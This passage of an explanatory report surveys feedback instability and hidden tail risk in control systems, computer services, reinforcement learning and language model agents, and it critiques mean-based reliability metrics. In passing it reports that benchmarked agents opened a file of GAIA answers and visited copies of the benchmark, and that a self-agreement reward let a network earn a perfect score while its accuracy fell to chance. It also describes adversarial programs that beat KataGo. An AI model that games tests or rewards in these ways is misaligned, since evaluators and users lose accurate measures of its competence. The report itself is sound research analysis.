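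Many LQG controllers have ample margins, but Doyle's result means that each design has to be checked. A designer can often regain margin by accepting slightly worse average performance, for instance by designing the estimator as if more noise were entering through the controls.

### Bursting in adaptive controllers

Another way to handle an uncertain system is to use an adaptive controller, which learns the system's properties as it runs. Adaptive controllers introduced a new kind of failure called bursting, in which the system suddenly oscillates after a long quiet period, then calms down again. Brian Anderson analysed the cause in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). "Excitation" here means enough variation in the signals for the controller to learn from.

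Suppose a heater raises a room's temperature by one degree for each unit of power, and its controller has to estimate this figure from past data. After weeks at a steady temperature, the controller has hardly changed the power, so the data contain almost no information about the heater's strength, and measurement noise can slowly push the estimate away from the true value. If the estimate drifts down to 0.4 degrees, the controller will use 2.5 times the right amount of power for every correction. An error of 0.1 degrees then becomes −0.15, then 0.225, and reaches nearly six degrees after ten corrections. These large swings provide the data needed to correct the estimate. The room then settles, and the drift can begin again.

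During the quiet period, the room temperature stays close to its target, and the fault is visible only in the estimate. The room's average error over a year might still be tiny. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described a related slow drift and noted that it does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters, so engineers used to ordinary controllers had no warning of it.

### The X-15 accident

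The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which contributed to a death. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller's designers wanted quick, uniform handling from thick air to the edge of space, which required gains close to the point of instability at all times. The MH-96 monitored the aircraft for oscillation at the frequencies where instability would first appear. It lowered the gain when it detected any and otherwise raised it.

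Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry. But the design achieved this by using up the stability margin, and the system was known to oscillate near its maximum gain.

The pilot, Michael Adams, died on the aircraft's 65th flight, on November 15, 1967. The timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, begins one minute after launch, with electrical arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electronics for almost three minutes. The plane slowly turned sideways and, near the top of its climb, went into a spin. After three turns it came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast and as far as they could go, and within another 17 seconds the aircraft was breaking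 up.

Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the flight in a computer simulation, using an 80% loss of control effectiveness on one side to represent the electrical fault. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, paused there, entered a spinning dive and developed the oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the accident or the recovery from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, whose design starts from a proof of stability, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. They tested a controller of the same general kind in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). There they wrote more cautiously that the interplay of aircraft and controller "might have led" to the crash.

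Their earlier paper also concluded that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe, but one simulated fault can't show that. Barshi and colleagues blame a combination of failures. Nobody had tested the experiment's motor for high altitude, the pilot's main instrument had two easily confused modes, and ground control kept reporting that all was well. But they attribute the break-up itself to the MH-96's oscillation, which Adams would probably have prevented by switching the system off.

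The 64 flights without a loss before the accident were weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three they could rule out only a loss rate above about 5% per flight. Analyzing the loop could have revealed much more. NASA (2015) reports that engineers had considered the oscillation harmless when looking at the control system alone. A pencil-and-paper method from before the accident predicts the oscillation that kept the pilot from recovering, and one of the investigators warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

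### Overloads that outlast their cause

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson and colleagues call a related problem in computer services "metastable failure". A temporary shock pushes a service into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the shock has passed. Before the shock, the service is like the ball in the shallow dip, stable against small pushes but vulnerable to a large one.

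Operators choose this vulnerable state because it is efficient. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests from memory lets the service accept 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

Huang and colleagues used hundreds of public incident reports and one case inside Twitter to collect 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and retries sustained more than half of the failures. These cases show that experienced operators fail to prevent metastable failures, but not how often such failures occur, because public reports over-represent severe and unusual incidents.

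*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small example in which a server can handle ten requests a second and normally receives five. A client gives up on a request after five seconds and retries up to five times. For ten minutes the load rises to 15 requests a second, then returns to five. In the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation, the server recovers if its queue can hold only 35 requests, but not if it can hold 150.

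A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients give up before the server reaches their requests, and it uses its capacity on answers nobody is waiting for. Each new request can lead to six attempts, so the server can receive 30 attempts a second when it can handle only ten. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so the answers arrive in time and the retries stop. Before the surge, the two versions behave almost identically because at half load the queue practically never reaches 35.

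The branching ratio in this example depends on the state of the system. On a normal day almost no requests time out, so there are almost no retries. Once the queue is long, nearly every attempt fails and leads to another. An operator who measured the ratio from normal logs would get a reassuringly low number that doesn't apply past the tipping point. In the model of Isaacs and colleagues, that point is around 40 requests in the queue with at least 30 waiting to retry.

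*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to components that stabilize themselves but destabilize one another. For example, a client retries to get its answer, which lengthens the server's queue, and the server works through that queue in order, which delays the client. In the paper's simulation, a server with a capacity of 35 requests per step stays overloaded at a normal load of 30. Handling original requests before retries can prevent this without extra capacity. The paper also describes an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating, which an overload monitor might not catch.

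### The same failure in language model servers

Experiments in 2026 produced metastable failures on servers that run language models for agents. Each time an agent calls its model, it sends the whole conversation so far. The server saves time by keeping its earlier computations on that text in a cache. If too many conversations are active, the cache drops the computations for some of them, and the server has to reprocess their full text. Every conversation then takes longer, so more of them overlap and the cache holds an even smaller share of them.

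In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on such a server. The server recovered within 20 minutes from a ten-minute surge of 33% in new sessions. After a surge of 100%, it did not recover in the following hour, although arrivals had returned to normal. The median wait for the first piece of an answer rose from about 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds. The server usefully completed only 17 new sessions an hour, down 88% from 138. Yet the number of individual model calls it completed fell by only 20%, so an operator watching that average would have seen a modest slowdown. Before the surge, the usual indicators of utilization, queue length and memory use had shown plenty of spare capacity.

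In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) ran 12 pairs of tests to separate the effect of a surge from that of ordinary overload. Both runs in a pair received the same sessions at the same times, and one also received a five-minute burst of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded until the end, and the reverse never happened. In two pairs, both runs degraded, so chance fluctuations at normal load can sometimes cause the same collapse. The size of the burst did not determine the outcome, since bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions caused a collapse while one of 17 did not.

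Recovering from the degraded state was harder than avoiding it. In a matched comparison, limiting new sessions rescued only one of seven collapsed runs, while suspending active sessions until the rest fitted in the cache rescued all seven within minutes.

Retries can have the same effect even when the cache is working normally. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) sent calls to a server at 0.6 times its capacity, except for a pulse of less than two minutes at 2.7 times capacity. Clients that gave up after two minutes could retry three times. Four attempts per call raise the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity, and in the 12 minutes after the pulse none of the new calls received an answer. With retries switched off, the server recovered in eight or nine minutes. With retries on and the server told to abandon calls whose clients had left, only 12 to 38% of the calls after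 the pulse got through. A cap on retries restored service but dropped many calls. Connecting each retry to the work already under way for the same call restored service and delivered every answer, though some arrived late.

Such storms are more likely if agents all retry on the same schedule. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in language model services, recommends that each agent increase its wait by a partly random amount after every failure.

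All of these failures occurred in the infrastructure around the models. The models' answers did not contribute to them, and some of the experiments used random text. The failures are still failures of agent systems, and they show that known loop equations can explain at least some destabilizing episodes.

### Early-warning signs

As a system approaches a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and its random fluctuations get larger because old ones have not died out before new ones arrive. Scientists have looked for these signs in lakes, climate records and financial markets. In a simple loop with gain g and a random disturbance of variance 1 at every step, the variance of the fluctuations is 1/(1 − g²).

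| Loop gain | Steps to halve a disturbance | Variance of fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Variance can easily give a false alarm. If the outside disturbances double in size, the variance quadruples, which looks just like a rise in gain from 0.5 to 0.9. The speed of recovery doesn't depend on the size of the disturbances, but it is hard to estimate from a short record. From 100 observations of a loop with a true gain of 0.9, an analyst will typically estimate a gain between about 0.81 and 0.985. A disturbance's total effect would be about five times its size at the lower gain and about 70 times at the upper.

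The problem is worse when a system rarely approaches a tipping point. A monitor that checks a system every hour and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks will produce about 88 false alarms a year. If the system approaches a tipping point once a year, nearly 99% of the alarms will be false, even if the monitor detects every approach.

The signs can also fail to appear, because they depend on the system approaching the threshold gradually. A sudden surge can push a system that was far from the threshold straight past it. The server that Lu and colleagues tested appeared to have spare capacity until the surge began.

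A direct measure of the relevant loop may work better there. Huang and Liu compared the memory that active sessions needed with the size of the cache. In one pair of runs, only one had a burst. In that run, the sessions needed about 60% of the cache before the burst and 140% ten minutes after it began, and the server collapsed. In the other run, demand peaked at 83% and the server stayed healthy. The ratio works as a stability margin, but an operator has to know which loop to measure.

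Instead of waiting for a disturbance, operators can also cause a small one of known size and time the recovery. Without a surge, Lu and colleagues' server used only about a twelfth of its capacity for processing prompts, yet it took up to 20 minutes to recover from the smaller surge. That slow recovery might have been a useful warning, but they did not test whether recovery time predicts collapse.

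### What carries over to language model agents

An agent's behaviour follows no known equations of motion, and its state includes everything in its conversation, its stored files and the outside systems it has changed. There is also no natural way to measure the size of a disturbance. Changing one word in an error message barely alters the text, but it may lead an agent to delete a table instead of trying again. An agent may also have a low gain on almost every input and a very high gain on a few, so a single measured gain can miss those few inputs, just as an average score can.

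Some engineers avoid the problem by treating the model as a source of outside error. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of models in control systems, uses standard theorems showing that a system's state stays within limits as long as the error does. This approach suits a robot whose ordinary controller receives occasional advice from a language model, particularly if a safety filter checks each command. It works less well for a self-directed agent that reads its own mistakes and bases its next step on them, because its errors then depend partly on earlier ones and may have no fixed limit.

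The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which small differences grow, and a positive value means that they grow exponentially. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) estimates it indirectly for a model's reasoning, from how widely the model spreads its attention over the text. The derivation justifies this linear formula only near the model's typical operating point, and a rare episode is likely to be far from that point.

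*False Fixed Points* states that nobody can read off the equations of a language model's loop, so it measures substitutes, such as how much the model's internal state changes after a small disturbance. If confident wrong answers came from fragile computations, they should be more sensitive to disturbance than confident correct ones. The experiments did not support this, so a model can be stable and wrong. Measuring sensitivity alone would also miss an agent that steadily repeats the same failed request for hours.

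Repetition of that kind may be easier to detect from the text. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) studies loops in which each output becomes the next input. It converts every output into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then tracks the path from one output to the next. Some loops settle, some alternate between a few positions and others keep wandering. The repeated instruction, rather than the choice of model, determined the pattern. This method could help developers find instructions that make a loop wander, but distance in meaning doesn't measure harm. An agent that settles on one action may have finished its task or be stuck in a runaway loop.

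*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the harness, the software around the model, acts as the controller and determines whether the whole agent is stable. The paper calls an agent stable if its expected progress towards the goal never decreases. Because expected progress is an average, an agent could meet this definition and still have rare runs that lose much of their progress.

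Exact methods apply to some loops inside a model. *Parcae* (2026) concerns language models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. Researchers know the equations for this loop and can approximate them with a linear system. The system's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks disturbances in particular directions, determine whether the state explodes. But this stability concerns the numbers inside the network during training and use, and an agent that uses a stable network can still be unstable.

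Researchers can measure closeness to instability more directly in groups of agents, where they can observe errors passing from one agent to another. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports an amplification factor for false statements in chains of agents, and *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits rates at which errors spread through a network. An operator can similarly estimate a branching ratio from ordinary logs, without equations of motion, by counting how many further failures or retries follow each failure. Quiet and busy periods need separate estimates, because Isaacs and colleagues' server would show a ratio near zero in quiet periods and a runaway overload in busy ones.

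## Experiments on mean reward and win rate in reinforcement learning and games

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and learns to take the better-rewarded actions more often. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. Most policies are now neural networks, and nobody can calculate their stability margins the way an engineer would for an autopilot. Researchers have therefore had to test whether a policy with a good mean reward or win rate also behaves well in its worst runs.

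### Measuring reliability separately

A training run is the whole learning process, which can include many thousands of individual runs. Chance affects this process, so the same algorithm can produce a good policy in one training run and a poor one in the next. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring this variation directly. They measured spread as the width of the range that contains the middle half of the results, and used expected shortfall to measure tail risk.

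| Where results vary | Spread | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within one training run | Range of the changes in score between tests | Average of the worst sudden drops, and of the worst drawdowns |
| Between training runs | Range of scores | Average score of the worst training runs |
| Between runs of a finished policy | Range of scores | Average score of the worst runs |

Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated robots, training each one 30 times per task and testing every finished policy in 30 runs. SAC and TD3 had the best median scores, which were about equal. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but both ranked relatively poorly for reliability after training. On 60 Atari video games, the algorithm Rainbow had a clearly higher median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The researchers compared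 reliability with median scores, not means, though they expected the same to hold for means.

These tests were too small to reveal rare failures. The comparisons also ranked the algorithms, which shows that one algorithm's worst runs were worse than another's but not by how much. The measures themselves are still in use, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies versions of them to agents that defend computer networks.

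### The interquartile mean

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different problem. Researchers were claiming progress from three to five training runs, so few that the ranking of algorithms could depend on luck. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that the median score became reliable only after 50 to 100 runs.

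A single game can also dominate the mean. On the usual scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play, two algorithms scored above 50 on the game *James Bond*. In a set of 55 games, that one score adds about 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as human-level play on every game would.

Their remedy was the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It ignores extreme scores but still uses half the data, so it can detect a real improvement with far fewer training runs than the median needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still uses it as the main measure, on the grounds that outliers can make a mean overstate an agent's typical performance.

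The trimming removes the runs that matter most to anyone interested in rare failures. In the invented log of 1,000 runs, the interquartile mean is $1 no matter how much the runaway loop costs. An agent that otherwise scored the same every time could fail disastrously in a quarter of its runs without changing the interquartile mean. Averaging hides part of the tail even before the trimming, because each score in the 26-game study is already an average over 100 test runs. A policy that earns nothing in one of those 100 runs loses only about 1% of its score.

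Agarwal and colleagues designed their measure to compare algorithms fairly, not to assess safety, and they recommended publishing other figures alongside it. A performance profile plots the share of scores above each level, so it shows the worst scores too. The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target such as human level. It counts anything above the target as equal to the target, so a very high score on one game can't make up for a very low one on another. Ranking algorithms this way changed the order of some of them. Recent algorithms had improved on average but seemed to have got worse at the games where they were below human level.

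### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for failures by choosing test conditions deliberately, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. In one simulated task, a policy drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In another, a policy had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting posture and failed if the body fell. A fall resembles a destabilizing episode because a lean that the policy doesn't correct grows under the body's weight.

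A search for failures needs examples to learn from, and a well-trained policy provides very few. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker and failed often. They trained a second network on these examples to predict the likelihood of failure from the track or the starting posture. To test the finished policy, they drew many random starting conditions, ran only the one that the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the policy failed.

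| Median number of runs needed to find one failure | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The humanoid policy had trained for about 300,000 runs. At a rate of one fall in 110,000 runs, a tester would need about 330,000 random runs, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall (by the rule of three). The falls would also be hard to detect in the mean reward, since they would lower it by less than a thousandth of a percent even if each one wiped out the whole reward for its run.

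A simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, needed about 10,000 runs to find a failure on the humanoid task. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid policies, because that policy had learned to handle those cases but still had other weaknesses.

Testing dangerous conditions more often than they normally occur exaggerates the failure rate unless the tester corrects for it. Uesato and colleagues tested this way and corrected by giving each failure proportionally less weight, so a failure from a condition tested 100 times too often counted as a hundredth of a failure. This method needed 15,000 runs to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. The advantage was smaller than in the search for a single failure because an estimate of the total rate has to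 cover every kind of failure.

They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid policy. After 500,000 runs of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, which left no basis for choosing among them. The guided method quickly eliminated the weak versions and selected one at least three times as reliable as the random test's choice.

This method depends on the finished policy failing in roughly the same ways as its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old faults and introduces an unrelated one, the network has no examples of it and may direct the search elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel to guard against this, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

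### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In a game, an opponent can search for the rare situations in which a strong player fails. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at a setting well above human level. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

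The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This estimate therefore gives no more warning than KataGo's win record does. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

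KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the network's design caused the weakness. Each defence failed against a newly trained adversary. When the defended programs searched 65,536 positions per move, the adversaries won 56% of games against the program trained on sample positions, 42% against the one trained for nine rounds, and 78% against the one with the new type of network.

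The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a different adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Training against a known attack was also effective and took little compute. But most of the successful new attacks used variants of the same ring, which the defended programs did not recognize, although humans find all the versions about equally easy to handle. No later work seems to have produced a Go program that withstands a freshly trained adversary.

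A win rate therefore holds only for the opponents in the sample. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary players and 3% against players who know its weakness. If one opponent in 1,000 knows it, the overall win rate is 98.9%. If that knowledge spreads to half the opponents, the rate falls to 51%, although the program has not changed. A single-number rating can't represent this weakness, because KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

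The Go studies do not measure how often such positions arise when nobody is trying to create them. They are probably very rare, since enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years and nobody is known to have exploited the weakness. Uesato and colleagues could estimate a failure rate because their search drew on conditions that occur in normal use. The Go adversary creates its own conditions, so its 97.3% win rate measures how exploitable KataGo is, not how often it blunders. For an AI agent that reads web pages or messages from strangers, both exploitability and the failure rate in normal use matter.

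Developers still cite records against available opponents to show that their agents are strong. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent for an online strategy game topped the public ladder for two months and beat the strongest humans and earlier bots. This is good evidence of skill, but KataGo had a comparable record before anyone trained an adversary against it.

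A win rate ignores the size of each loss. In Go, losing by half a point and losing half the board both count as one defeat. This hardly matters there, because the rules treat all losses alike, but it matters a great deal when the outcomes are sums of money. A trader who sells insurance against a rare event can win on 99.5% of days and still lose money on average.

### Safe on average

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning train a policy to earn reward while limiting its cost, a number that rises with each unsafe act, such as touching a hazard. The usual goal is to keep the mean cost per run within a budget. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested policies from five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per run. They calculated the average cost of the worst tenth of runs to check what the mean leaves out.

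The worst tenth of runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25, and no policy kept that average within budget. Many of the policies also had a mean cost over the budget, which would already have revealed the problem. But on one task, an algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19, under the limit, while its worst tenth of runs averaged 139 and the rest only about 6. On another task, a policy with a mean cost of 20 averaged 204 in its worst tenth, so practically all of its cost came from those runs.

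Making the algorithms more cautious did not fix this on a navigation task, where Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including some that penalized the tail directly. As the penalties increased, the policies earned almost no reward, yet the worst tenth of runs still had costs above about 130. On simulated walking and running tasks, several methods brought the tail within the cost limit and kept a high reward. The difference seems to depend on whether safe, successful runs are common enough to learn from, though Tetteh and Fleming found this pattern in only eight tasks and do not claim that it is the cause.

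The worst tenth is also a broad definition of a tail. Each estimate averages the ten worst of 100 runs, so it measures fairly common failures.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the opposite tail, where results are exceptionally good. It points out that two policies with similar mean rewards can differ greatly in how often they produce such results, and that training on the mean can make these results disappear. The mean can hide rare failures in the same way, but a method that makes brilliant answers more common does not necessarily prevent disastrous ones.

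### Collapse during training

Reinforcement learning is a feedback loop because a policy's actions supply the data for its next update, so training failures can reinforce themselves. Since 2025, researchers have described many such collapses in language models. *Ring-lite* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes rewards that dropped steeply after a few training steps and never recovered.

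*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces one collapse in a small language model trained on tasks that require several tool calls. The model uses special markers to show where a tool call begins and where its turn ends. It kept tool calls and ordinary replies apart at first, but then stray markers began to appear in the replies, and training reinforced them until the model produced little except an opening marker followed by an end marker. Its score fell abruptly to nearly zero, but the share of outputs with misplaced markers had been rising beforehand, so counting them would have given some warning. The model still performed fairly well when the testers changed the format, so it had not lost its skill entirely. Training it on correct examples beforehand prevented the collapse, although a second model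 still collapsed occasionally after the same treatment.

In that case the reward fell, but it can also rise to its maximum while the system fails. Some methods train a model without an answer key by rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reproduces the resulting collapse in small networks. The network learns to give the same answer to every question, so it always agrees with itself and earns a perfect reward, while its accuracy falls to chance. To detect this failure with Chan and colleagues' drawdown measure, a tester would have to apply it to accuracy on separate questions rather than to the reward.

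The spread of rewards can reveal problems that the mean hides. Many methods have a language model attempt each task several times and reinforce the attempts that beat the group's average. If the model always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, its mean reward stays at 0.8, but every attempt at a given task earns the same reward, so the model has stopped learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these failures, recommends watching for a spread that falls to zero while the mean does not.

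Whether a training run collapses can depend on chance. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, while three algorithms were learning to control a simulated robot. All three had been earning similar rewards, but the widely used PPO collapsed and did not recover, while SAC and TD3 carried on. Zhang and colleagues found that internal measurements had drifted before collapses, but they identified the drift in hindsight, so how often similar drift occurs without a collapse is unknown.

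In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a reward scheme that had seemed stable collapsed midway through training when the run began from a different starting point. Three runs without a collapse rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only collapse rates above 63%.

Published averages may leave out such collapses. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a training run in which a model's accuracy fell to zero. The researchers repeated the run with the same random seeds, which are supposed to make random events repeatable, and the collapse did not recur. They disclosed the collapse but used the second run for their results.

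## Experiments that run the same agent many times

Chance also affects agents after training, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, small rounding differences on busy servers can change a word, and every later step builds on that word. Researchers can use this variation by giving the same agent the same task several times. Any difference between a good run and a bad one must then come from something that happened during the run.

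### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers, such as refunds and changes to bookings. For a single task, pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts. If the agent succeeds with probability p and its runs are independent, this equals p^k. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Pass@k is instead the probability of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

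*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. The drop would have been much larger if all the tasks were equally hard, because an agent with a 61% chance on every task would have a pass^8 of 0.61^8, or about 2%. An agent that always solved 61% of the tasks and never solved the rest would have a pass^8 of 61%. GPT-4o's 25% is between these two figures, so it must have found some tasks much easier than others. For example, it would get both of its scores if it always solved a quarter of the tasks and solved each of the others 48% of the time. It would then be erratic only on the second group, and an operator could rely on it for the first, but couldn't tell from either score which tasks were in which group.

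More recent results on harder tasks show the same pattern. Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software, each taking about 20 rounds of tool calls. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed three runs of each task by each of 22 models. The counts imply a success rate of about 24% for single runs and a pass^3 of 12.5%. Pass^3 would be 1.3% if every model had the same chance of success on every task. All three runs failed in 65% of model-task pairs, and results were mixed in the other 22.5%.

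Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs, and raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates it. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task. Cubing its 80% success rate gives a pass^3 of 51%. But only four of the ten ways to pick three of those runs avoid the failure, which gives 40%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the second method, unlike the first, is right on average.

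They also warn that if all five runs succeed, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Yet an agent with a 55% success rate would succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, five successes therefore can't rule out a success rate that low, at which pass^8 would be below 1%.

Repeating the same tasks also reveals little about how an agent would do on new ones. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 20 tasks, so more runs per task would not remove it.

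An average over tasks can rise while many of the tasks get worse. Milletarì and Kundu tested the language model Qwen-3.8-27b on 507 tasks from Thinkingbox, a benchmark of simulated business work, before and after further training. The success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five areas of business. The observed rate rose on 291 individual tasks but fell on 126, about a quarter of the total. Some of the falls are probably due to chance, since only 164 of the rises and falls combined were statistically clear.

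Even pass^k barely registers rare failures. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a pass^8 of 99.2%.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure an agent's reliability separately from how many tasks it completes. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web and working with files. The second was τ-bench's airline tasks, of which they used 26 of the original 50 because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

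Every model attempted each task five times, with the randomness in its word choice set to zero where the developer allowed it. In further tests, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail 20% of the time. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics compare | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Outcomes, tools, order of tools and costs across repeated runs | Outcomes and costs vary a lot, and smaller models are often more consistent |
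| Robustness (3) | Accuracy with and without failed tools, new formats or new wording | Most models cope with failed tools and new formats, but some are sensitive to wording |
| Predictability (3) | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Confidence has become more accurate overall, but on GAIA newer models are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety (2) | How often runs break rules, and how badly | Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

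Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

The two trends are hard to compare because the scales differ. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even a poor agent gets a fairly high reliability score, partly because it can fail consistently. The least accurate of the 15 agents has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. Reliability therefore had less room to rise than accuracy. The fall in violations is encouraging, but the researchers identified violations using a language model, which can make mistakes.

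Accuracy scores also have problems. While checking their software, the researchers found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers. In many cases, agents had also gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers have since blocked these routes.

### Three reliability formulas

In the first version of the study, outcome consistency depended only on whether all five runs of a task agreed. The formula divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. But the researchers used a variance corrected for small samples, which made the ratio 5/4 whenever the runs disagreed. The result was then −0.25, which the formula replaced with zero. Four readers noticed the mistake. The corrected formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate.

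| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The corrected score is still too high when an agent has only five runs. An agent that succeeds or fails at random with equal probability should score zero, but its five runs will often lean one way by chance, so its average score is 0.2. The Princeton researchers defend the formula as a description of the runs that took place, which is reasonable, but an operator wants to know about future runs.

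The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that does harm of the worst grade in 1% of tasks and otherwise breaks no rules would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks would get the same score, since 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99.

Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of the overall reliability average to avoid hiding rare catastrophes, but the score is also an average and can hide them too. They cite Kaplan and Garrick for the formula, although Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing risk to this product. The two agents do differ on the separate severity score, with 0 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

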